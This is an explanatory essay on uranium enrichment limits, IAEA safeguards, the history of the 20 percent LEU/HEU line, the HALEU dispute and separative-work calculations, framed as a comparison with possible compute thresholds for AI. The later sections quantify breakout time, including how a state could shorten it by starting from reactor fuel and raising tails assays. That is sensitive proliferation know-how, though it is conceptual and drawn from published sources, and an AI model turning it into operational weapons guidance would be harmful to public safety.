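# Uranium enrichment limits and breakout time, and whether AI has a comparable measurable line

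## What enrichment is and what a numerical limit has to do

Uranium enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium. Slightly enriched uranium fuels most of the world's nuclear power stations, and highly enriched uranium can form the core of a bomb. Because the same machines make both, nuclear agreements use numbers to separate peaceful from dangerous uranium: how far a state has enriched it, how much the state holds, and how long the state would need to turn that stock into the material for one weapon. People who work on controlling AI have asked whether some number could do the same for AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) has an appendix on the analogy between uranium and computing power. Whether the analogy holds depends on what the uranium numbers measure and why they work.

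### Why uranium needs enriching

Natural uranium is a mixture. About 99.3 percent of it is uranium-238 and about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, two forms of the same element that differ only in the number of neutrons in the nucleus. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus readily splits, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. If on average at least one of these splits another uranium-235 nucleus, the process keeps itself going, and physicists call it a chain reaction. Uranium-238 absorbs too many neutrons without splitting to sustain a chain reaction on its own. In natural uranium it outnumbers uranium-235 by about 140 to one, and most types of reactor cannot run on such a mixture. (The main exception is a Canadian design that uses heavy water.)

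The two isotopes cannot be separated chemically because they behave almost identically in chemical reactions. But they differ in weight by about one percent, and a gas centrifuge exploits that difference. The operator feeds uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a gas that is about two thirds uranium by mass, into a cylinder spinning at very high speed. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, so the gas near the axis becomes a little richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas very little, so operators link hundreds or thousands of them into cascades, in which each machine passes its richer gas forward and its poorer gas back. The plant produces two streams, the enriched product and a depleted remainder called the tails.

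The enrichment process has no built-in stopping point. Gas centrifuges can produce both the uranium that power reactors use and the uranium that weapons use, according to *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress. An operator can rearrange a fuel plant's cascades to produce uranium for weapons. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) names the speed of that conversion and the ease of hiding centrifuge plants as the two main difficulties in controlling the technology.

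The problem is worse because reactors consume fuel by the tonne, while a bomb needs only some tens of kilograms of uranium. The physicist John Holdren calculates in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026) that a large power reactor takes about 20,000 kilograms of uranium enriched to 5 percent a year, which some 2,900 modern commercial centrifuges can supply. The same centrifuges could enrich enough uranium for roughly 15 to 30 bombs a year, depending on the type of bomb. By his figures, before the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025, Iran had too little enrichment capacity to fuel its single power reactor but enough in theory for at least six bombs a year. A limit on the number of centrifuges is not enough on its own, partly because a plant too small to be of much civil use can still be dangerous.

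### The enrichment scale

The enrichment level is the percentage of uranium atoms that are uranium-235. (The IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, counts by weight instead, but the two figures never differ by more than about a third of a percentage point.) Nearly all commercial reactor fuel lies between 3 and 5 percent, according to the Office of Nuclear Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025), a guide from the US Department of Energy. The main steps from the mine to the weapon are these:

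| Enrichment level | Name | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.7% | Natural uranium | Feed for enrichment plants; fuel for a few reactor types |
| 3 to 5% | Low-enriched uranium (LEU) | Nearly all commercial power reactors |
| From 5 or 10% to just under 20% | High-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), the upper part of the LEU range | Research reactors; most advanced reactors now in development |
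| 20% and above | Highly enriched uranium (HEU) | Naval reactors, some research reactors, weapons |
| About 90% and above | Weapons-grade uranium, the upper part of the HEU range | Weapons; a few research reactors |

Only the 20 percent boundary has a settled legal meaning. The IAEA classes uranium enriched to 20 percent or more as direct-use material, which a state could make into an explosive without further enrichment, and anything below that as indirect-use material. "Weapons-grade" is a looser term for the enrichment level weapon designers prefer. Holdren points out that 60 percent uranium, the highest level Iran is reported to have produced, would be enough for a powerful explosive, though the weapon would be heavier or have a smaller yield than one made from weapons-grade uranium.

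### Safeguards and the significant quantity

Someone has to check the numbers, and in most of the world the IAEA does. It uses declarations, measurements and inspections, together called safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires every member state without nuclear weapons to accept these safeguards. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 sites. Much of the work is bookkeeping. Operators record how much material enters, leaves and remains in each part of a plant, and inspectors test the records against their own measurements. The IAEA also installs seals and cameras to monitor the facilities between visits.

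Inspectors also need to know how much missing material is too much. For this the IAEA uses the significant quantity, which its 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* defines as the approximate amount of material from which the making of a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for HEU and 75 kilograms for LEU. Only the uranium-235 counts, so one significant quantity of HEU is about 28 kilograms of uranium at 90 percent enrichment and 125 kilograms at 20 percent. For LEU enriched to 5 percent, it is 1,500 kilograms of uranium, so the yearly fuel supply of one large reactor contains about 13 significant quantities.

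Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that the significant quantity is used to set the inspectors' timetable. The IAEA aims to visit often enough that no state can divert a significant quantity between inspections. Writers often mistake the figure for the minimum needed for a bomb, but it includes an allowance for material lost in processing, and it is not a critical mass, the smallest mass that sustains a chain reaction. For plutonium, the other main bomb material, the IAEA uses 8 kilograms and the US Department of Energy uses 4. Moore estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it adopted the lower figure, on a budget that is already too small. The number therefore reflects money and politics as well as physics, and if a weapon needs less than the official figure, a state might divert enough for one while staying below the amount the IAEA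 aims to detect.

### How an AI model is trained and run

The AI model behind a chatbot is a network of connected units, and the strengths of the connections are numbers called weights. In training, developers feed the network enormous amounts of text, images and other data while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, the main stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers then refine the model in a stage called post-training. All this work is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (short for floating-point operations), and a model's total is its training compute. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the law blog Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026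 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A chip's speed is a separate quantity, measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). A hundred thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about twelve days at full speed to reach 10^26 FLOP.

Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, but companies serve so many users that, by 2024, Sastry and colleagues judged that most AI computation already went to inference. At large scale, both training and inference run on AI chips in data centres. Newer "reasoning" models also work through intermediate steps before they answer, which uses more computation during inference and gives better results on hard problems in mathematics, programming and science.

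### Four tests of a dividing line

Suppose now that someone has to draft a limit. The drafter wants a number that permits the benign form of an activity and excludes the dangerous one. It can be a cap, above which an agreement forbids the activity, or a trigger, above which extra duties apply. The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers, relied on caps, whereas the IAEA's 20 percent line works more like a trigger, because material above it calls for closer and quicker checking. For either kind of limit the drafter has four questions to ask:

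1. Can outsiders measure the quantity?
2. Does a physical law tie it to the danger?
3. Is there a gap between what benign use needs and where danger begins?
4. Does crossing the line leave time to act?

A limit must first be measurable so that inspectors can check whether a state is complying. If an operator declares that a steel cylinder holds a tonne of uranium at 4 percent, an inspector can weigh it, send a sample to a laboratory and compare both results with the operator's records. The inspector can then seal the cylinder so that the next visitor need only examine the seal. Inspectors can do all this without trusting the operator or knowing the state's intentions. The measurements do have errors, partly because some uranium always remains in pipes and filters, where it is hard to measure. The IAEA therefore has to judge whether a discrepancy in the books is larger than the known uncertainty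 would explain. The more serious weakness is that inspectors can measure only the uranium they can find. A centrifuge plant uses little power and can look like any other industrial building, so Wood and colleagues consider it impractical to search for an undeclared one from a distance.

A numerical limit should use a quantity that is easy to measure and closely related to the danger. Enrichment level is related to the danger because uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. The lower the share of uranium-235, the more neutrons are absorbed and the more material a chain reaction requires. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021) gives this as the main reason why power-reactor fuel is not a weapons threat, since the necessary mass soon becomes impractical to deliver. At 4 percent, no quantity of uranium metal will explode. Better engineering cannot change this, so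 a treaty drafter can set a limit knowing that it will mean the same thing in ten years. But the mass required falls steadily as enrichment rises, without a sharp cutoff, so someone still has to choose where to set the limit.

An enrichment limit is easier to set if no legitimate user needs uranium enriched to near that level. An ordinary power company buys fuel at 3 to 5 percent and a weapon designer wants about 90, so a cap of 5 percent would not restrict the company. Few technologies with both civil and military uses have such a wide gap between them. Some other uses do fall within the gap. Naval reactors and some research reactors run on highly enriched uranium (HEU), although the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* counts its non-military applications as few. Many of the advanced reactors now in development would use high-assay low-enriched uranium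 (HALEU), just under the 20 percent line. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* argues that HALEU is itself usable in a weapon, though in larger quantities than weapons-grade uranium. Holdren takes the milder view that an explosive becomes possible in theory at about 20 percent but is hardly practical there. If the Union of Concerned Scientists is right, the new reactors would bring large amounts of weapon-usable material into ordinary commerce below the 20 percent line, and a drafter could rely only on the gap between 5 percent and somewhere below 20.

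The last test is the response window, the time left to act after a breach is detected and before it becomes decisive. Inspectors cannot physically stop a state. As Wood and colleagues put it, safeguards are meant to detect misuse early enough for governments to intervene. The IAEA estimates that a state would need 3 to 12 months to turn diverted LEU into finished metal components for a weapon, but only 1 to 3 weeks from HEU in the form of a pure compound and 7 to 10 days from HEU metal. (These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs.) In a July 2025 letter, the IAEA reminded Iran that it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of HEU within a month. Diversion of LEU would therefore normally leave governments some months to respond. With HEU, the state could finish the work before the inspectors' next visit, so most of the useful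 warning has to come earlier, when the state begins to enrich towards 20 percent.

The length of that earlier warning varies widely. The usual measure is breakout time, the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon, not counting the time to build it. The Congressional Research Service reports that under the JCPOA's limits Iran would have needed at least a year, and that by May 2025 US defence intelligence put the figure at "probably less than one week". The definition of HEU had not changed, but Iran had installed more and better centrifuges and built up a larger and more highly enriched stock. A drafter who wants to keep breakout time at a year or more therefore has to limit centrifuges and the stock as well.

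## Choosing the level: why the line stands at 20 percent

The boundary between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium began as an export rule. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that governments share uranium and nuclear technology for peaceful use, a policy called Atoms for Peace. American officials also saw a market, since a country that bought a small research reactor might later buy a power station. In August 1954 the US National Security Council backed the export of research reactors, provided that their fuel was "of less than weapons grade". The government had not officially defined that phrase. *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* (Brown and Glaser, 2016) traces the definition to a memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC).

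### The 1954 memorandum

Hafstad wanted to ensure that no foreign country received enough uranium for even one small weapon. He defined "small" as a yield of one kiloton, compared with 15 to 20 for the first atomic bombs. Using information from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, he recommended two rules. Uranium enriched to 10 percent or less could be sent abroad in any amount, because it was "not suitable for any practical weapon". Uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent could be sent only if the total held by any one country stayed below a limit, which fell as enrichment rose, to about 31 kilograms at 20 percent.

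He wrote that a country holding the full permitted amount of 20 percent uranium might in theory make a single one-kiloton weapon, but that this "would require the utmost ingenuity".

Hafstad set the limit above 10 percent, the level considered safe in any quantity, to preserve reactor performance. A research reactor supplies neutrons for experiments and for making medical isotopes, and more highly enriched fuel allows a smaller core and a more intense supply of neutrons. American research reactors ran on uranium enriched to 93 percent. Hafstad estimated that a reactor using 20 percent fuel would need only 20 to 25 percent more uranium-235 than the American ones, which "should not result in large sacrifice in cost or usefulness". Brown and Glaser conclude that he chose 20 percent to limit the loss of performance and the added cost, and that the cap on quantity was meant to offset the extra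 risk.

### How the quantity limit disappeared

The second half did not last. Hafstad had assumed that most customers would want very low-power reactors, and that 100 kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for "three to perhaps fifty" of them. American companies instead sold several larger reactors, each with 20 to 30 kilograms of 20 percent uranium in its core. One such reactor used up most of a country's allowance, and after the first refuelling, with the spent fuel still stored on site, the country could easily exceed it. Countries with bigger plans, such as Germany and Japan, would soon have exceeded their allowance in any case.

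In 1958 the United States gave up the 20 percent limit as well and began to export weapons-grade uranium. Hafstad's quantity rule became meaningless because it would have allowed each country too little of this material to run a reactor of any size. Most of the reactors already abroad switched to the new fuel. American exports of highly enriched uranium reached almost 2.7 tons in 1967 alone and totaled almost 18 tons by 1978. The Soviet Union did much the same. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), the two powers used research reactors to build alliances and together supplied weapons-grade fuel to about forty states that had no nuclear weapons.

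India's first nuclear test, in 1974, brought back the 20 percent limit for new reactor exports. In 1978 the United States started a programme to develop low-enriched fuels to replace HEU in research reactors. In 1980 the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a large study led by the IAEA, recommended that research reactors use fuel of 20 percent or less, which it said was internationally recognised as "a fully adequate isotopic barrier to weapons usability". The IAEA's first safeguards glossary, also from 1980, drew the line between direct-use and indirect-use material at 20 percent, according to an article by the physicist Edwin Lyman that Moore quotes. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States and Russia worked together to convert the reactors they had exported so that they could run on 19.75 percent fuel.

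Nobody revived the quantity limit, and Brown and Glaser found no sign that the 1978 programme considered it. Uranium enriched to 20 percent, which had been acceptable only in small amounts in 1954, was acceptable in any amount by 1980. The IAEA's definition of indirect-use material implied that nobody could make an explosive from it without enriching it further, which Hafstad had not believed.

### Where the danger begins

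A larger mass can partly make up for lower enrichment, because a smaller share of the neutrons escapes through its surface. But below about 5 or 6 percent, uranium-238 absorbs so many neutrons that no mass is large enough for an explosive chain reaction. Hafstad put the limit at 5 percent, and more recent writers put it at 6.

Above that floor, the necessary mass falls steeply and smoothly as enrichment rises. Hafstad's limit followed this curve. By IPFM's calculation, his rule allows 100 kilograms at 10 percent enrichment and 31 kilograms at 20 percent, so doubling the enrichment cuts the allowance by more than two thirds. Between 19 and 21 percent, however, the allowance falls by only about a sixth, and uranium's properties do not change abruptly at 20 percent.

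The regulations change abruptly at 20 percent. The significant quantity is three times as large for LEU as for HEU, so an inspector treats 380 kilograms of uranium at 19.75 percent as equivalent to 125 kilograms at 20 percent, though the two materials are almost identical.

The rules on guarding uranium against theft have an even larger step at 20 percent. Shea (1978), in *Physical Security Assurances for U.S. Nuclear Exports*, a paper for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), summarised the export rules of the time. The strictest class, Category I, covered material that could make "a significant contribution to a nuclear weapon". Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more entered this class once it contained 5 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount in 25 kilograms of uranium at exactly 20 percent. Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*,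 points out that uranium below 20 percent never enters Category I under American or international rules, in any quantity. Ten tonnes at 19.75 percent can therefore legally have weaker protection than 25 kilograms at 20 percent.

### The dispute over HALEU

For decades this step in the rules mattered little, because uranium just below 20 percent was rare outside research reactors. New reactors that would run on HALEU are changing that. Most of their designers favour 19.75 percent, since more uranium-235 almost always makes a reactor easier to design and the rules discourage going higher. Among American designs, according to Maize's *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons*, TerraPower's Natrium reactor will use fuel averaging 18.5 percent and Oklo's Aurora will use 19.75 percent.

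The supply is growing too. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy made its third round of conditional HALEU allocations, for a nuclear-powered NASA mission to Mars and a small reactor that will serve the US Air Force (World Nuclear News, *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations*, 2026). In November the Swedish company Blykalla hired the enrichment company Urenco to produce HALEU for its first commercial reactor, and deliveries from Urenco's English plant should begin in the early 2030s. The companies have not disclosed the enrichment level (Patel, *Blykalla Secures World's First HALEU Enrichment Contract for a Commercial Lead-Cooled Reactor*, 2026).

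In *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium*, published in *Science* in June 2024, Kemp, Lyman and three other specialists argued that the 20 percent line is no longer adequate. The other three included Richard Garwin, who had helped design the hydrogen bomb, and Frank von Hippel, a co-founder of IPFM. Using unclassified data, the five estimated that uranium enriched above about 12 percent could make a practical weapon, and that at 19.75 percent a weapon would require between several hundred kilograms and about a tonne. The reactor projects that the US government is funding have cores with several hundred to many thousands of kilograms of high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). A single reactor might therefore hold enough for a bomb, which was never true of a research reactor.

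Kemp and colleagues also asked how regulators had lost their original caution. After a new study in the mid-1960s, the AEC wrote security rules that exempted any quantity of uranium enriched below 20 percent, and in 1979 the NRC adopted the same threshold. The reasons are still classified. Kemp and colleagues suggest that regulators saw only small amounts of HALEU, scattered among research reactors, and thought it implausible that thieves would rob several at once. The AEC's industry advisers also expected reactors to run on plutonium, a much better bomb material, so the risk from HALEU would have looked trivial by comparison. Reactors never made that shift because uranium turned out to be plentiful and cheap.

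Kemp and colleagues proposed that power reactors use only fuel enriched to less than 10 to 12 percent. If operators kept using more highly enriched fuel, they recommended Category I protection for quantities large enough for a weapon. Category I protection is meant to prevent theft, while the present rules for HALEU are meant only to detect it early. Kemp and colleagues also asked Congress to order a new study by weapons laboratory experts, with an independent review because the Department of Energy is promoting HALEU.

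Their most dramatic warning was that countries with unrestricted HALEU "would be only days away from a bomb". This is probably too strong even if they are right about the material. The IAEA's shortest estimate, 7 to 10 days, applies only to HEU that is already metal, and some reactor fuels would take longer to process. But the IAEA's estimate for LEU is months because it assumes that a state must first enrich it further. If a state could use HALEU directly, it would save much of that time.

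The American Nuclear Society (2024), the nuclear industry's professional body, disagreed with almost all of this in an open letter to *Science*. It wrote that research reactors around the world had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion. It said that making a bomb from advanced reactor fuel would be highly complex, and impossible with certain types of fuel. It argued that the United States should not redefine weapons-usable uranium alone, because the current definitions came from international agreement through the IAEA. It also objected that the article prejudged the study it called for. The society deferred to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, on whether HALEU could explode.

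In a January 2025 letter that Maize quotes, Kemp, Lyman and von Hippel answered that the existing standards date from a time when HALEU was used only in small quantities. The good 60-year record comes from handling kilograms, so it is weak evidence about handling tonnes. On acting alone, they pointed out that each state is responsible for its own nuclear security and that the United States had set the first HALEU standards by itself.

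Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, doubted that the simple formula behind the 12 percent estimate works for uranium of such low enrichment. They also went back to a witness Kemp and colleagues had cited, J. Carson Mark, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos until 1973. Mark told Congress in 1984 that one could imagine an explosion with uranium enriched to as little as 10 percent, but he said this was possible "on paper" and called the penalties "quite tremendous". He also warned against "blind black and white categorisation" of uranium, and was willing to consider fuel enriched to 50 percent for research reactors.

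Their better argument concerns cost. Kemp and colleagues had written that a 10 to 12 percent threshold would let many designs proceed "with only modest economic consequences". Cosgrove and Read found that the only support for this was the proceedings of a workshop on microreactors, which hardly discussed enrichment. They expect the effects to be much wider:

- The smallest reactors lose so many neutrons through the surface of the core that they need more highly enriched fuel to run at all.
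- Reactors that use fuel in the form of tiny coated particles, which can survive very high temperatures in an accident, could often manage below 10 percent if they were large, but the smaller ones would not be viable.
- Fast reactors, which include Natrium, need more than 12 percent if they run on uranium. Under a lower cap, their developers would have to abandon them or turn to plutonium.

The last of these is a serious problem for the proposal. A United States test showed that plutonium from ordinary reactors works in a bomb, so a cap that pushed developers towards plutonium could increase the danger it was meant to reduce. Cosgrove and Read prefer to weigh the risks of each enrichment level against its benefits. They agree that a study is reasonable but see no reason to assume it would recommend a lower limit.

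The US government responded on 2 January 2025 with *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks* (Hruby, 2025), which neither accepted nor rejected the 12 percent figure. Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, wrote that the risk depends on the type of reactor and on the enrichment level, quantity and form of its fuel. Her agency had regularly evaluated HALEU in largely classified reports and was "finalizing plans" to commission a study from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The administration changed later that month. No such study appears to have been published by early December 2026.

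In June 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a broad revision of its security rules, under an order from President Trump to reduce unnecessary burdens. It expects the changes to save industry and the agency at least $561 million over 30 years. Even so, the proposal would make owners of HALEU protect it more strongly against theft, which suggests that the concern has spread beyond the five critics. The Union of Concerned Scientists, Lyman's employer, criticized most of the plan in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) but called this provision a "bright spot". The proposal would not change the international line between LEU and HEU.

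The participants still disagree about how difficult it would be to build a HALEU weapon. Lyman reports that public documents from the US national laboratories call the direct use of HALEU in weapons impractical but not impossible, and most of the participants could probably accept that wording. The evidence that would settle the matter is classified. Lyman's 2025 proposal avoids some of the problem because it leaves reactor designers free to use HALEU. It would give Category I protection to any quantity that contains about 20 kilograms or more of uranium-235, or roughly 100 kilograms of uranium at 19.75 percent. That is about three times Hafstad's allowance for a whole country, and both rest on the idea that below 20 percent the quantity matters as much as the enrichment level.

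### Physics and convention in the line

Physics sets the floor at about 5 or 6 percent, above the level of ordinary reactor fuel, and the steep curve beyond it. The 20 percent line is a convention, based on a judgement about what reactor customers would tolerate. The United States dropped it in 1958 and took it up again after 1974, without any discovery about uranium in between.

A convention can still be useful. Inspectors can measure enrichment precisely, so everyone can tell which side of the line a batch is on. The line only has to be roughly right, because uranium enriched to 19 percent is nearly as dangerous as uranium enriched to 21 percent. It matters more that states use the same figure. When the conversion of research reactors began, 20 percent gave fuel designers in many countries a common target, and it was low enough to remove weapons-grade uranium from the reactors they converted.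 A line with a better technical basis but less support might have achieved less. The need for shared support is the strongest reason to change the definition only by international agreement, as the American Nuclear Society insists.

But the convention depended on more than the enrichment level. In 1954 the 20 percent level came with a limit on quantity. After that limit was forgotten, the scarcity of HALEU happened to keep quantities small, but large commercial reactors would end that scarcity. Designers have also learned to use fuel enriched to just below 20 percent, so much of the new fuel will be at 19.75 percent and little of the old safety margin will remain. A state that holds such fuel could also enrich it further for a weapon, in a time that depends on the remaining separative work.

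## Measuring the work that remains: separative work units

The enrichment level is a poor guide to how far a stock of uranium is from weapons grade. Reactor fuel at 4 percent has already had about three quarters of the enrichment work it needs to reach 90 percent, even though it is still 86 percentage points short. Uranium at 20 percent has had about nine tenths of the work, though it is less than a quarter of the way there in percentage points.

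This happens because enrichment means removing uranium-238, and most of it goes early. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 4 percent enrichment, 24 of those are left, and at 20 percent only four. At 90 percent there is one for every nine atoms of uranium-235. *Another Dirac* (Bernstein, 2010) compares the task to looking for needles in a haystack, which gets easier as the share of needles rises. The plant also has less and less material to process. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, a tonne of natural uranium could become 120 to 130 kilograms of power-reactor fuel, 26 kilograms of typical research-reactor fuel, or 5.6 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium.

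### Feed, product and tails

Let F be the mass of the feed, the uranium that goes into the plant, and P and T the masses of the product and the tails. Let f, p and t be their enrichment levels, written as fractions (3.67 percent is 0.0367). No uranium disappears, so two equations hold:

F = P + T

fF = pP + tT

The first balances total uranium, and the second balances uranium-235. Together they show that a plant needs (p − t)/(f − t) kilograms of feed for each kilogram of product. With natural uranium as feed and tails at 0.3 percent, one kilogram of product at 3.67 percent takes 8.2 kilograms of feed and leaves 7.2 kilograms of tails.

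The same bookkeeping works on a real plant. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for two linked cascades at Iran's Natanz pilot plant over three months of 2024. Iran fed in 207.1 kilograms of uranium enriched to nearly 5 percent. It got back 7.5 kilograms at nearly 60 percent, 62.6 kilograms at about 5 percent and 137 kilograms of tails at up to 2 percent. If those percentages are treated as exact, about 10.4 kilograms of uranium-235 went in and about the same amount came out.

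### The value function

The balance equations do not show how much work the plant did. The rise in enrichment is a poor measure of that work, because the same machine raises enrichment more with some mixtures than with others. Barzashka and Oelrich point out in *Separation Theory* that a centrifuge filled with a single pure isotope would run as usual but enrich nothing.

The physicist Paul Dirac found a better measure in 1941, while working on isotope separation for the British nuclear weapons programme. He never published the paper. Rudolf Peierls and Klaus Fuchs, who was already spying for the Soviet Union, wrote what became the standard account, according to Bernstein. The method gives each kilogram of uranium a "value" that depends only on its enrichment level x:

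V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The separative work is the total value of what comes out minus the total value of what went in:

Separative work = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f)

With the masses in kilograms, the result is in separative work units (SWU).

The value measures how well sorted the uranium is. It is zero for an equal mixture of the two isotopes and rises towards either pure isotope. It is unrelated to price. A kilogram of tails at 0.3 percent has a value of 5.8, compared with 4.9 for natural uranium and 3.0 for reactor fuel at 3.67 percent. Separative work is the change in total value. For the kilogram of reactor fuel above, the product and tails have values of 3.0 and 41.6, and subtracting 39.9 for the feed leaves 4.7 SWU.

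The formula has this shape so that a centrifuge is counted as doing the same amount of work at every enrichment level. A centrifuge acts on all molecules alike, but Peierls and Fuchs reasoned that its effort is useful only where two unlike molecules meet, and the share of such pairs is proportional to x(1 − x). The small change in enrichment that one machine produces is therefore also proportional to x(1 − x). When the machine splits its gas into one stream slightly above x and one slightly below, the total value rises in proportion to the square of that change times the second derivative of V. For this gain to be the same at every enrichment level, the second derivative has to be 1/(x(1 − x))², as it is for Dirac's function. Analysts can therefore add up the work of successive stages and compare the work needed to make a tonne of reactor fuel with the work needed to make a few kilograms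 of bomb material.

The SWU measures separation, not energy, so a given job takes the same number of SWU in a gaseous diffusion plant as in a centrifuge plant. The World Nuclear Association puts the electricity use of the old diffusion plants, which pumped the gas through porous barriers, at about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU and that of modern centrifuges at about 50.

### How much work each level embodies

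The table applies these equations to natural uranium at 0.711 percent, in a plant that leaves tails at 0.3 percent. The last two columns give the share of the work to reach 90 percent that has already been done at each level, under two assumptions about the tails of the later stages.

| Enrichment level | Natural uranium per kg | Work per kg | Share done, if later tails are natural uranium | Share done, if later tails are 0.3% |
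|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | 8.2 kg | 4.7 SWU | 73% | 64% |
| 5% | 11.4 kg | 7.2 SWU | 78% | 71% |
| 20% | 48 kg | 38 SWU | 92% | 90% |
| 60% | 145 kg | 125 SWU | 98% | 98% |
| 90% | 218 kg | 193 SWU | 100% | 100% |

Making one kilogram of uranium at 90 percent requires about 30 kilograms at 3.67 percent, if the later stages strip their feed back to the natural level. Producing those 30 kilograms took 140 of the 193 SWU, so only about 52 remain. Dividing 4.7 by 193 puts the work done at only 2 percent because it counts just one of the 30 kilograms. Starting at 20 percent, the plant needs 4.6 kilograms, which took 177 SWU to produce, and at 60 percent it needs 1.5 kilograms, which took 189.

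Gilinsky (2010), in *Remembrances of Dirac*, calls such results counterintuitive for the uninitiated. His example is that enriching a batch of 5 percent fuel to bomb grade takes much less work than making the fuel did. According to the table, it takes between a quarter and two fifths as much.

The totals depend heavily on the tails. If the first plant leaves tails at 0.2 percent, a kilogram of uranium at 90 percent takes 227 SWU. With tails at 0.5 percent, it takes 154. The share of the work already done at each enrichment level varies much less. If later stages strip to the natural level, the share done at 3.67 percent is 77 percent with the lower tails and 66 percent with the higher. The share done at 20 percent stays between 90 and 93 percent, and the share done at 60 percent stays between 97 and 98 percent.

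An operator chooses the tails level by weighing the cost of uranium against the cost of separative work. Bernstein compares this to making orange juice. If oranges are cheap, it makes sense to squeeze each one lightly and use more of them. *Uranium Enrichment* (Platov, 2025), a lecture by a speaker from the Russian fuel exporter TENEX, gives the trade-off for a kilogram of uranium enriched to 4 percent. Producing it takes 9.0 kilograms of natural uranium and 5.3 SWU with tails at 0.3 percent, or 7.4 kilograms and 6.5 SWU with tails at 0.2 percent.

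A state in a hurry can make the same trade with its reactor fuel. Barzashka and Oelrich consider a plant just large enough to fuel one big power reactor, about 109,000 SWU a year. In a year, it could produce enough HEU for 20 bombs from natural uranium, or for 52 from fuel enriched to 3.3 percent. If the operator let the tails rise from 0.3 to 1.2 percent, it could produce enough for 85 from that fuel. This last option wastes 30 percent of the uranium-235 in the fuel, so it suits a state with plenty of fuel and little time. The work remaining to a bomb therefore depends partly on how much material the state can spare.

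### Why published figures differ

Most published rules of thumb come from this calculation with different inputs. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that enriching to 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the effort, which matches the last column of the table. Bernstein's figures, for a target of 95 percent and tails of 0.25 percent, imply that 69 percent of the work is done for fuel at 4.4 percent and 90 percent for uranium at 19.9 percent. Figures from Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, imply 69 percent for Iran's "up to 5 percent" material and 97 percent for its "up to 60 percent" material. Iran Watch assumes true levels of 4.5 and 54 percent because the IAEA reports only the upper limits.

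The claim that uranium at 20 percent is 97 percent of the way to weapons grade comes from counting atoms. The Iran Times, a newspaper, assigns 80 percent of the effort to reaching 3.5 percent enrichment, another 17 percent to reaching 19.75 percent, and 3 percent to the rest. Those figures are shares of the uranium-238 atoms removed, and they would equal shares of the work only if every atom took the same effort to remove. By the separative work formula, assuming the later stages strip their tails to the natural level, the three steps take 72, 20 and 8 percent of the work. The atom count therefore understates the work left at 20 percent by a factor of nearly three.

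The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also uses its 90 percent figure to explain why the 20 percent line matters. But the share of the work done is already 86 percent at 10 percent enrichment and rises smoothly from there, so the work curve gives no special support to a line at 20 percent.

### Iran's 60 percent uranium

In March 2026 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said he had offered to dilute the country's highly enriched uranium. Goldston (2026), in *Iran’s Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, used separative work to judge how large a concession that was. By the IAEA's calculation, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent on the eve of the June 2025 attacks. Goldston puts the work in this material at about 55,330 SWU, or 125 SWU per kilogram, as in the table. Iran's other enriched uranium represented 54,540 SWU, so the 60 percent material accounted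 for about half of the total.

The uranium enriched to up to 60 percent was a small part of the stockpile by weight. In May 2025, according to IAEA figures used by Iran Watch, Iran had about 409 kilograms at up to 60 percent, 275 kilograms at up to 20 percent and 5,509 kilograms at up to 5 percent. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* estimates that the centrifuges then enriching uranium could do about 43,800 SWU a year. At that rate, 55,330 SWU would take them about fifteen months.

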